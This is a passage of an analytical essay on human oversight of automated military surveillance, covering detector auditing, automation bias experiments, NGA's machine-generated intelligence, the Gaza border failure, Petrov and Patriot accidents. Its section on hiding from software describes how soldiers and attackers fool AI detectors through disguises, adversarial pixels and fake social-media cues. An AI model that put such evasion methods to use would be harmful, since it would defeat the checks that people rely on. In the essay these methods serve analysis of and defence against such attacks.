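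Limits on retention address the harm that surveillance does even when no strike follows. Staff might delete footage of people and vehicles after 30 days unless it triggered an alert or a named officer extended the period. But investigators may need old footage to find out why a strike killed civilians, and auditors need it to look for missed events. A compromise would be to keep the records behind every nomination, plus a small random sample of everything else, and to restrict access to both.

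Missed events are hard to audit. About one in 20,000 of the tracks that the strait radar leaves unflagged at its middle threshold is a real event. An analyst who reviewed 300 random unflagged tracks would spend 15 hours and almost certainly find nothing, which could create false confidence. Auditors would do better to compare the radar's record with the cable company's fault reports, or to examine tracks that scored just below the threshold.

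They could also arrange for a ship to stop near the cable 40 times without telling the analysts. Even if the detector caught all 40, it might still miss as many as 7% of similar stops, at 95% confidence. The result would apply only to the kinds of stop the testers had thought of.

Finally, someone needs the authority to switch a detector off. The analyst who keeps opening alerts about drilling rigs will probably notice the problem first, but may hesitate to cut off a headquarters' alerts on her own judgement. Standing orders could let her suspend nominations immediately while the camera keeps recording, and give a senior officer a day to decide whether to shut down the detector. The headquarters would also need a fallback, such as patrols or a simpler sensor. Without one, the pressure to switch the detector back on might be hard to resist.

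### Can anyone control data that never stops?

Human judgement from the start of collection would defeat the purpose of automation if it meant approving each observation, because people can't review everything that continuous collection produces. Reviewing every track from the radar for three minutes would take 500 hours a day, which would require more than 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

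But people can approve a system without approving each of its alerts. Five people could examine the radar's purpose, labels, tests and threshold in two weeks, which is about 400 hours of work in total. Doing this twice a year would take less time than reviewing two days of tracks.

van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, describe the two kinds of approval as prior control and realtime control. Prior control leaves time to think, but the people exercising it know less about the situation that will arise. Realtime control has the opposite strengths. The Dutch researchers recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping realtime control for late adjustments.

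They also say that a machine may handle tasks without moral significance, such as moving around, but must not act autonomously in any way that influences the outcome of a moral decision. These two conditions can conflict, because the drone's route past the farmhouse influenced the officer's decision. Prior control could resolve this with a standing rule that the drone must film every suspected launcher from two opposite sides before nominating it. The officer would then have seen the house without anyone having to review each route.

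Early approval can be as meaningless as late approval if a commander signs 60 pages without reading them. It can also divide responsibility among so many people that nobody answers for the result. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite an analysis that divides the process, from the political decision to go to war to an individual attack, into 24 stages, with no single moral decision maker. Naming one person for each approval would help investigators but would not ensure that the person is competent.

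Approvals can also go out of date. The ICRC notes that training data can lose its value quickly once a war begins, because each side changes its behaviour to surprise the other. Civilians also change their behaviour. An approval signed in March, before the drilling season, could be dangerously wrong by June, so each approval should have an expiry date.

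## Which watching tasks a machine can do unattended

Even a recent approval is worth little if the machine can't do the job. A machine watches unattended when nobody views its feed or checks its findings before they reach the people who use them. A person may still have chosen the area, labels and alert threshold in advance. All three views of where people belong depend on which jobs a machine can do unattended.

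### Two traits that favour automation

Michael Schaffner, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, a U.S. government research centre, proposed a general test in his conference paper *On the Automation of Intelligence, Sensing, and Reconnaissance Systems in Low UDR* (2016, first drafted in 2015). He looked for traits that the successfully automated systems of his day shared, and found two.

The first is that the sensor needs little feedback while it works. A radio antenna that records the same frequencies around the clock never needs redirecting, but a drone following a car does, because the car may turn off the road or stop under a bridge. The more a sensor moves, and the more often its orders change, the more it depends on someone interpreting what it has just recorded.

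The second trait is a high understanding-to-data ratio, or UDR. Schaffner modelled it on the signal-to-noise ratio, which describes how clearly a radio signal stands out from interference. "Understanding" is how precisely people have defined what they want to know, and "data" is the amount and variety of what the sensor collects. Understanding is low when an operation aims to find out what is going on at a location, and much higher when it aims to find out whether there is a vehicle there. The ratio describes the operation rather than the machine, so the same camera can have a high ratio in one job and a low ratio in another.

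Schaffner illustrates this with home security. A homeowner can simply ask a guard to report what happens while the house is empty, because the guard can work out what is worth mentioning. Contact sensors detect only whether a window is open or closed, and they are reliable enough to summon the emergency services automatically. Cameras fall between guards and sensors. Before a camera can report a parcel, the owner has to decide where couriers may leave parcels and point a camera at each place. Having the camera report any movement is much easier, but then the owner has to sort through the clips.

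### Nobody can calculate the ratio

Engineers can measure the "data" half of the ratio by counting the types of data, working out how common each type is, or calculating entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the data is. The "understanding" half has no unit, and Schaffner admits that there are few measures of it, even rough ones. He ranks his examples by judgement, so two assessors who disagreed about a task could not settle it by calculation.

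The ratio is also a doubtful guide to adding sensors. Schaffner argues that collecting more data can only lower the ratio, and so make automation harder, unless people also understand the problem better. At the invented strait, adding a camera as a second sensor raised the share of alerts that were real from 9% to 63%. Schaffner could reply that the camera also improved understanding, but then the ratio explains the result only after someone has measured it by other means.

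The ratio also ignores the consequences of a mistake. The two traits help to predict whether a machine will answer correctly, but not whether a wrong answer would be tolerable. Schaffner's best example of a high ratio is missile defence, in which a few radar returns are enough to launch an interceptor.

Even so, it is sound advice to ask a narrow question, limit what the sensor has to handle, and be suspicious of any task that nobody can specify in advance.

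### Four tasks

The table applies both traits to four tasks, two from each side of doctrine's division.

| Task | Activity | Feedback needed while collecting | What people want to know | Data | Suited to unattended work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | Surveillance | Little | Is something fast approaching? | A few measurements per object | Yes, for detection |
| Wide-area drone video of a town | Surveillance | Some, if the drone must follow events | What is going on? | Vast and varied | No |
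| Drone survey of a road | Reconnaissance | Little, if the route is fixed | Width, slope, craters, fallen trees | A lot of video, all of one road | Mostly |
| Search for one mobile launcher | Reconnaissance | A lot | Where is it? | Vast and varied, with an enemy hiding the answer | No |

Software can detect aircraft unattended more safely than it can identify them. Radar does well because position, height and speed describe an approaching object almost completely, but they don't establish whose aircraft it is or what its crew intends. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* got both wrong about an aircraft that their radar had correctly detected.

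Wide-area video does badly on both counts. Schaffner's main example of a low ratio is a very similar case, a drone with a video camera that watches different regions of the world. The operators want to recognise almost any object or event and can't list them beforehand. Weather, turbulence, changing angles and half-hidden objects make the pictures harder to read. The ratio would rise if the software only had to detect whether a vehicle had entered a marked zone, but then it would no longer monitor the town in general.

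By contrast, planners of the road survey can fix the route before take-off and write down most of what they need. If the video is blurred, the drone can fly the route again. Some parts remain open-ended, because picking places where an enemy might ambush a convoy takes imagination.

The launcher search shows why an unmeasured ratio is a problem. The question is very narrow, but the launcher might be in a barn, under a net or on the move, and each possible sighting changes where the drone should look next. Someone could call the ratio high by focusing on the question or low by focusing on the data. The search needs constant feedback, so the first trait is enough to classify it.

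Surveillance and reconnaissance both include tasks that suit a machine and tasks that don't. A rule that left all surveillance to machines would include the video of the town, which they handle badly. It would not cover the road survey, a reconnaissance task they could mostly do.

People can also come to rely on a machine for a broader task than it was built to do. *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems* (Hart, 2020), a literature review by a U.S. Air Force major, describes sensors that flag unusual objects for an analyst. If commanders repeatedly order airstrikes on what these sensors flag, their staff may begin to treat an anomaly detector as a threat detector, even though it still works exactly as specified and was never built to identify threats.

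### What machines can make of an open scene

Schaffner also wrote that AI could not "begin to address effectively" making sense of human actions in open-ended environments, and that this would remain true for the foreseeable future. In a footnote he dismissed forecasts of great leaps within 10 to 20 years as grandiose. Ten of those years have now passed.

Machines are now good at finding familiar kinds of objects in aerial images. A common test is DOTA, a collection of 2,806 aerial images in which people have marked planes, ships, vehicles, bridges and other objects. *Strip R-CNN* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean average precision of about 83% on DOTA. This measure combines how many of the objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right. The share of correct alerts in a real operation could differ from 83%, because it also depends on how rare the targets are.

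Software can also answer questions about video without anyone writing rules for them. Google reported in May 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model scored 84.8% on Video-MME, a set of multiple-choice questions about videos lasting from seconds to an hour. *MINERVA* (2025), by Nagrani and colleagues, tested harder questions that took several steps of reasoning to answer. The best model got about 66% right, compared with about 92% for people. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

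These results refute Schaffner's claim that machines could not even begin, but they don't show that a machine can watch a town unattended. In both video tests, a person had already chosen the clip, asked a question about it and supplied the possible answers. To keep watch unattended, the software would have to find the minute worth asking about among thousands of uneventful hours. That is a different skill from answering questions well, which is useful to an analyst who is already suspicious.

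Performance also falls when the surroundings change. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) trained software to sort satellite images by land use and tested it on images from later years. The software got about 53% right overall but only about 32% in Africa, its worst region. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis and colleagues, 2019) added artificial snow, fog, blur and other damage to photographs, and detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their normal performance.

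Both tests are old, and models trained on far more pictures should do better. But reporting results separately by region and weather is still the right method, because an overall average would have hidden the failures.

Faster retraining may help. Whitworth (2025), in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, described a system called GAMBLER with which NGA can train a new detection model in the field in hours or days instead of months. A unit that moved from desert to forest could have a new detector within the week, but would need time to test it.

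### "Machine-generated GEOINT"

NGA already sends out intelligence that no person has checked. It labels these products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and maps). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that Whitworth, then the agency's director, said the label means readers are looking at something that "has not been touched by human hands".

The label surrounds the product and includes a matrix showing whether a machine exploited the image, which means working out what it shows, or only disseminated the result. In the second case, an analyst could have done all the interpretation. Software fills in the matrix too, using the information in the product. NGA told Breaking Defense that it could not release a picture of the template or the full wording.

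Whitworth said that combatant commanders, the defense secretary and the president need to know what they are looking at so that they can ask further questions. That makes very busy people responsible for questioning what they read. A president who reads that a machine found six launchers at a base can ask whether it was right, but somebody must then find an analyst who can open the image.

Accounts of when this began differ because some describe the labelled products that existed by early June 2025, while another describes a more ambitious kind expected by June 2026. *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* (Jamison, 2025) places Whitworth's remarks in the first week of June 2025, when the agency had already adopted the label. ExecutiveGov also gives June 2025 for the new disclosures. Politico reported in September 2025 that Whitworth expected Maven to begin sending commanders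 wholly machine-generated intelligence by June 2026, with the help of large language models.

Whitworth said that in targeting, warning and the safety of navigation, a model may have to be "humble enough to accept that a human needs to double check". These exceptions to unattended work do not match doctrine's division either, since warning is a surveillance task.

### Speed figures and accuracy figures

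NGA says on its website that Maven can tell objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", but gives no figure. As with the Maven Smart System, most of the public figures are about speed or volume. Analysts sorted through 40% more imagery in a year with the help of computer vision, according to Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA’s Whitworth Says*. An analyst who looks at more images may find more targets, or may spend less time on each image and make more mistakes.

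In his 2025 speech, Whitworth said that nothing in targeting was more vital than telling combatants from non-combatants. He then said that the best measure of the year was how quickly the models reached a conclusion. Their delay had improved by 80%, he said, but a fast wrong answer would also count as progress by that measure.

His one figure about errors concerned the agency's Maritime Safety Office, which warns ships of hazards. The office uses software to categorise 1,100 messages a day, with 35% fewer data entry errors. This is evidence of better quality, although he did not say how many errors there had been before. It is also about sorting text, which has little bearing on whether software can recognise a launcher.

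Whitworth spoke of "millions of detects" a day, so even a small error rate would matter. If there were two million and 99% were right, 20,000 would be wrong every day. The agency's current director, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, told Congress that the volume of incoming data will more than triple by fiscal 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026). At the same accuracy, the number of errors would grow with it. Neither Whitworth nor Bredenkamp gave an error rate.

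An NGA programme could produce better evidence. In August 2024 the agency announced a pilot to accredit computer vision models for national security, aiming to set a government standard for robustness and reliability (DefenseScoop, 2024). NGA says accreditation provides a standard way to evaluate models and identifies where they need to improve. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, one of them for Maven. Accreditation shows that someone has examined a model against set criteria, but to judge whether the model can work unattended, an outsider would also need the pass mark, the test images and the results for each kind of terrain.

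In the agency's ordinary work, the division of tasks between machines and analysts is close to what Schaffner's traits would suggest. Computer vision has the narrower task of helping analysts choose images. The analysts then work out "what it means", in the words of Rear Admiral Baker, quoted by MeriTalk.

### How well people watch

A fair test of a machine compares it with the person it would replace, and people are poor at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes. The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the task and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948).

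Mackworth's volunteers sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. They had to press a key whenever it took a double step, which happened twelve times in each half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26% in the second, and 27% or 28% after that. Mackworth found that this decline disappeared if people took turns every half-hour, or if someone told them after each signal whether they had caught it.

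Later researchers have found the same decline many times but disagree about its cause. In a meta-analysis of 42 studies, See, Howe and colleagues (1995) concluded that watchers often become less able to tell signals from non-signals. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that much of this evidence comes from a statistical artefact, and that people may instead become less willing to respond. McCarley and Yamani (2021) found both effects, together with more frequent lapses of attention. The cause matters to a headquarters because an order to report anything doubtful could reduce watchers' reluctance to respond but not their lapses of attention.

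People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools among cluttered objects, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. On a quiet border, targets could be far rarer than that.

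These are laboratory results with volunteers and artificial signals. A soldier guarding sleeping comrades has more reason to concentrate, but also works longer shifts and is more bored.

Software doesn't get tired, but its misses follow a pattern. If a detector misses a grey inflatable boat at dusk, it will probably miss the next one in the same conditions, and so will every copy of it along the coast. Human lapses are more scattered, and two guards seldom drift off at the same moment. An enemy who finds a machine's blind spot can exploit it repeatedly, so a machine that misses less than a person is not automatically the safer watcher. The two would do better together, with the software watching continuously and people working half-hour shifts to check samples of what it ignored.

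### The Gaza border, 7 October 2023

In December 2021 Israel finished a new barrier around Gaza, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and machine guns that soldiers could fire remotely. On 7 October 2023 fighters led by Hamas broke through it in many places, killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The Israeli military's own inquiry, published in February 2025, and earlier press investigations point to three separate failures. Only one of them concerns sensors, though commentators often cite the attack as a failure of automated surveillance.

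At the start of the attack, Hamas used small drones and gunfire to disable cameras, communications equipment and remote-controlled guns. Commanders could no longer see much of the border, and soldiers who had relied on distant screens and weapons had few comrades nearby. This is a strong argument against relying on fixed sensors to guard a barrier without troops in reserve. But software could raise an urgent alert when several cameras suddenly fail together under rocket fire, and a headquarters could decide in advance whom to send.

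The second failure was in interpretation. According to the military's inquiry, intelligence officers believed that Hamas was deterred and did not want a large war. They thought it could attack at up to eight points on the border, but it had prepared more than 60 routes. During the night before the attack, they noticed unusual activity, including fighters switching on Israeli SIM cards. Senior officers discussed these signs but explained them as harmless, for example as part of an exercise. The collection systems had worked, but the officers interpreted the signs to fit what they already believed, and they would probably have interpreted another sign from a more sensitive detector the same way.

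Other people had drawn the right conclusion, but their superiors did not act on it. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Israel had obtained a Hamas plan more than a year before the October 2023 attack. The plan called for drones to knock out the cameras and automated guns at the outset. In July 2023 an analyst warned that a Hamas exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Surviving soldiers who watched the camera feeds at the Nahal Oz observation post told journalists that they had reported fighters rehearsing near the fence for months. These accounts come from interviews after the attack, when everyone knew which warnings had been right, so they can't show how many similar warnings had been wrong.

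Human observers were watching the screens at Gaza, so the case did not test unattended machines. It is evidence against relying only on a person at the screen, and against relying on sensors that the enemy can see and shoot. The observers had local knowledge that software lacks and noticed changes in routine that nobody had written a rule for, but they had no power to move a battalion. An automated system would also have needed reserve troops and commanders willing to believe its warnings.

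### Hiding from software

Hamas hid its intentions more than its men, but most armies also try to deceive the sensors. People have long used nets, dummy tanks and darkness to fool human observers, as the Chinese army's concealment from American aircraft in Korea showed, and software adds new weaknesses to exploit.

The Pentagon's research agency DARPA once trained a detector to recognise people by having Marines walk around it for several days. It then challenged eight of them to reach the detector without setting it off. Paul Scharre recounts in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) that all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human guard would have noticed a walking tree at once, but the detector had learned to recognise walking people, not to flag unusual moving objects. This is only an anecdote about an early system,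 but the trial was a good one because the Marines could devise their own ways to evade detection.

Simple tricks can work on aircraft too. After Russian crews laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers in 2023, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of U.S. Central Command, said that this made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise a plane. A human analyst would probably still recognise it. Decoys are meant to cause the opposite error, in which an observer identifies a target that isn't there. Ukraine built wooden copies of its American rocket launchers, and The Washington Post reported in 2022 that they had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Those decoys worked even though people had presumably approved the strikes.

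Hart describes more technical attacks, such as changing a few pixels, which can make software misclassify an object that a person would still recognise. At worst, an attacker with access to the data could make an object disappear from the results without any analyst knowing. Swapping key words in a report for their opposites can also make a program summarise it wrongly. Hart tested none of these attacks herself, and changing the pixels in a military data feed is far harder than in a laboratory.

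Hart's most useful warning is about the Air Force's plan to let publicly available material, such as social media posts, direct its sensors automatically, a practice called cueing. An enemy could exploit this without touching the sensor, by posting fake photographs of a launcher in the north while moving the real one through the south. The drone would then look in the wrong place even though it was working perfectly. Hart argues that analysts are less likely to notice such a trick the further they are from the original data.

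Combining different kinds of sensor makes decoys more expensive. The enemy must add a heater, metal and a radio to a wooden launcher to fool them all, and at some point the decoy costs nearly as much as the missile fired at it. Combining sensors helps less against hiding, because a launcher in a tunnel is invisible to most of them.

Deception affects some of the four tasks more than others. Nobody gains much by disguising an ordinary road from a survey drone, unless an army wants to hide a mined bridge. The crew of a mobile launcher, however, may spend the whole day avoiding detection. Schaffner's two traits don't cover whether anyone has a reason to make the machine wrong, but this could easily be added as a third. If someone does have a reason, testers should repeat DARPA's trial in the terrain and season of the operation, and offer soldiers a reward for evading the detector.

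## Whether people who receive alerts check them

An enemy gains little by fooling a machine if a person then catches the mistake. Each of the three views depends at some point on people catching such mistakes. An officer who approves strikes has to notice when a target nomination is wrong, and an analyst has to question today's alerts even if her superiors approved the detector months ago.

People who receive alerts can fail to check them properly in two ways. Automation bias leads them to accept an output they should have checked, while algorithm aversion leads them to reject a machine's output in favour of their own judgement even when the machine is more reliable.

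### The West Point experiment

The most direct military evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which tested 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, in May 2025. The cadets had to decide whether a plane was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with some features hidden and 7 or 10 seconds for each round.

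In each round the cadet answered first. In some rounds no recommendation followed, and that answer was final. In the others, the cadet received a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst" and could keep the first answer or change it. The researchers described the algorithm or analyst as either extensively tested or still in testing, and they decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

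The comparison group was 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough to check the answer themselves.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
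| The same, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row is the most useful because it leaves out rounds where the advice was right, in which nobody could follow wrong advice. Wrong advice misled the cadets about one time in 12 and the public more than one time in six. The 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

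Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. But the counts appear to include people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. If half of the advice was right, both groups switched towards correct advice in only about one in ten of the rounds where they received it. It seems this was mostly because they already agreed with it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

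The cadets may have resisted wrong advice more because they were better at the task. The public got 52% right in practice, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. However, the gap may be larger than it looks. With only two possible answers, wrong advice can mislead only a person whose first answer was right, and the cadets' first answers were probably right more often.

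The experiment also does not show that education about AI explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis this knowledge did not predict who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets came from a single American academy in 2025 and were 72% male, while the public sample came from nine countries in 2022 and was 43% male. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit, and their mistakes harmed nobody.

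Two features of the design matter more when applying the result to alerts. First, the advice was wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system might be right nearly always. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with an erratic one. Second, every participant gave an answer before seeing the machine's, but an analyst who opens an image with a yellow box already drawn on it sees the machine's answer first.

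### An older survey and a newer simulation

The public's answers came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. The probability of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least background in AI, 25% among those with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

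The curve is suggestive, but about half of the advice was right, so switching wasn't always a mistake. The survey also reached few experts, with only 25 of about 9,000 people fully answering both quiz questions about AI. People who got every practice round right later switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The West Point analysis, which had far fewer people, found no significant link between following wrong advice and either background or practice scores.

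*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI answers before a person does, using 17 participants in a virtual-reality drone flight. One of the researchers works at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. As the drone passed over an object, a marker turned red if the AI classed the object as a target and blue if it did not. Participants had about two and a half seconds to press a button for "target" or "non-target", and they knew that the AI was imperfect.

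When the marker was right, people got about 87% of the objects right with a fast AI and 90% with a slower one. When the marker was wrong, accuracy fell to 50.2% with the fast AI and 61.1% with the slower one. Baker and colleagues argue that the delay gave people time to form their own impression, so a false cue made them hesitate instead of complying. But the fast AI was also less accurate by design, so the difference can't be attributed to timing alone. The experiment had 17 participants, so the exact size of the effect is also uncertain.

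### "Accept, accept, accept"

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, has described an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it. According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, and could see little of why the software had flagged them. This is a secondhand account of one man's experience, and it doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong. Accepting a hundred correct targets in a row is not a mistake, but his clicks would have looked the same if some of the targets had been wrong.

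Manson also said the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Processing a target probably covers more than approving it for attack. In the Iran campaign, American forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day after the first three weeks, according to a CSIS figure in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

The time a person could spend checking each target depends on staffing, which the military has not disclosed. The table assumes that each checker spends a full 12-hour shift checking targets, without breaks. Its figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real headquarters.

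| People checking each day | 400 targets a day | 1,000 targets a day | 5,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 minutes each | 3.6 minutes | 43 seconds |
| 20 | 36 minutes | 14.4 minutes | 2.9 minutes |
| 100 | 3 hours | 72 minutes | 14.4 minutes |

If two people had to check every target independently, each would have half as long. The number of staff matters as much as the number of targets, so it is hard to conclude anything from the rise to 5,000 targets alone. If staffing stayed the same, though, the rise would have cut the time for each target by 80%.

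In a clip broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work on twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day without a day off, they had an average of five minutes per target. If the Iraq planners worked eight hours a day, five days a week, they had roughly 50 to 100 working hours per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and the 2003 planners may have spent much of their time on work other than checking. But if his figures are roughly right, the time saved is far too large to have come only from typing and copying.

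U.S. Central Command says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to as little as seconds, as Manson recounted in an interview with Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. That speed could be harmless in finding the nearest aircraft, but it is worrying in deciding whether a building is a barracks.

### Petrov and the Patriots

Two cases from before the current generation of AI show what a person needs in order to doubt a machine.

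Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites. A siren sounded, and the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were already tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

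Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. His reasoning, he told The Washington Post in 1999, was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radars could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, and in the minutes that followed they detected nothing. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust.

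Popular accounts often overstate Petrov's role by crediting him with single-handedly preventing a nuclear war. He had no power to launch anything. His job was to judge the warning and report his judgement to his superiors, who would also have seen the radar data. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and a confirmation from him would have made it harder for them to wait. Much of the story depends on interviews he gave years later.

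Crews of American Patriot batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had much less opportunity to question the system's output. Patriot is an air-defence system that can classify a radar track and, in its automatic mode, fire at it. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two accidents, which killed three people, partly to faults in its automated tracking and in the equipment that distinguishes friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

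On 23 March a battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado was flying back to its base, and its identification equipment had probably failed. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the battery was working alone because much of its communications equipment had not arrived. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they fired, killing both airmen. The ministry found that the crew's training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms.

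On 2 April another Patriot unit mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers readied in case the unit had to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers caused it to fire, and the pilot died.

| | Petrov | The crew that fired on the Tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A warning that made little military sense, with ground radar as an independent check | One radar's classification, no friendly reply and no link to the wider network |
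| Time | Minutes, with more evidence on the way | About one minute |
| Authority | Could call the warning false, but could not launch | Could fire or hold fire |
| Apparent cost of wrongly doubting the machine | A delay in the Soviet response | A missile hits their own radar |

The crew had more authority than Petrov but could make less use of it. Petrov could check his warning against what he knew about nuclear strategy. The crew had little to check theirs against, and they would have been the first to suffer if it was true. In the F/A-18 case, the officer had no real chance to refuse, because the automatic setting turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

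van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person who gets a decision without enough time or information becomes a scapegoat for faults in the design. At a hearing of a congressional human rights commission in September 2026, the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn made a similar argument about software that recommends targets. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, as Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported. Mysyshyn pointed out that the person who presses it may lack the time, the information or the ability to challenge the recommendation.

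### Ignoring a correct alert

Petrov is famous because he correctly judged a missile warning to be false. An officer who dismissed a warning of a real attack on a hunch would be remembered very differently, so a headquarters should not want analysts who simply distrust their machines.

The USS *Vincennes* may be an example of the danger. It shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard, as Kevin Baker (2026) recounts in *Kill Chain*. Cook blamed a machine's warning, but Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected its output.

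The U.S. Navy's 1988 inquiry supports a more limited version of their reading. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but it did not identify the aircraft to the captain as an airliner. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and transmitting a military code. An operator could have checked the altitude on a display, but under stress the crew relied on what they told one another.

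Outside the armed forces, people may rely on AI too little more often than too much. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering quiz questions with AI help, cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found this pattern, although it depends heavily on context. Military debate concentrates on the danger of relying on AI too much. Kahn and colleagues suggest that this is partly because people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction, even when the outcomes are equally bad.

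False alarms give analysts a good reason to stop paying attention. In the invented strait, where only 9% of alerts were real, an analyst who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 91% of the time but miss every ship that mattered. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well analysts check alerts. A headquarters needs to know separately how many false alerts its analysts accept and how many real ones they reject. Pushing analysts to reject more alerts would reduce the first number but could increase the second.

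### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Checking an alert against an independent second source has the best support from real cases. Petrov's doubts grew when the ground radars detected nothing, while the crew that shot down the Tornado had no network to check against. A second person looking at the same screen may not count as an independent source. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (2025) points out that a flawed AI can lead several operators into the same error, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

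Baker and colleagues simulated teams by combining their participants' answers. Teams of eight were right only 74% of the time with false cues from the fast AI. They reached 100% with the slower AI, but that figure should be treated with caution. If eight people are each right 61% of the time and err independently, a simple majority vote would be right only about 73% of the time. The rest of the improvement probably came from the way the simulation weighted answers by response time. The safer lesson is that a second checker should not see the first machine's label and should preferably use a different sensor.

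Having analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's is promising and easy to try. The drone experiment is consistent with it, despite the confusion between speed and accuracy. Better evidence comes from Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), who tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice about replacing ingredients in meals. One was to ask for the person's own answer first. Together, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did, but participants liked them less. The task was very different from choosing targets, and answering first takes time. An analyst can't form her own opinion of 5,000 images a day, so a staff would have to reserve the method for nominations or for a random sample of alerts. It also can't help when the analyst sees only one frame, chosen by the software.

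Showing people how uncertain a system is helps only if the figure is accurate and they can act on it. The cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good judgement, since a tested system deserves more trust, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was right. The same readiness to believe a label would make an inflated confidence score more dangerous. In a study of income predictions, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but did not make the decisions they reached with it more accurate. One reason may be that people often had no extra knowledge to contribute when the model's confidence was low. A low score is most useful to an analyst who has another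 source to check, such as a second camera.

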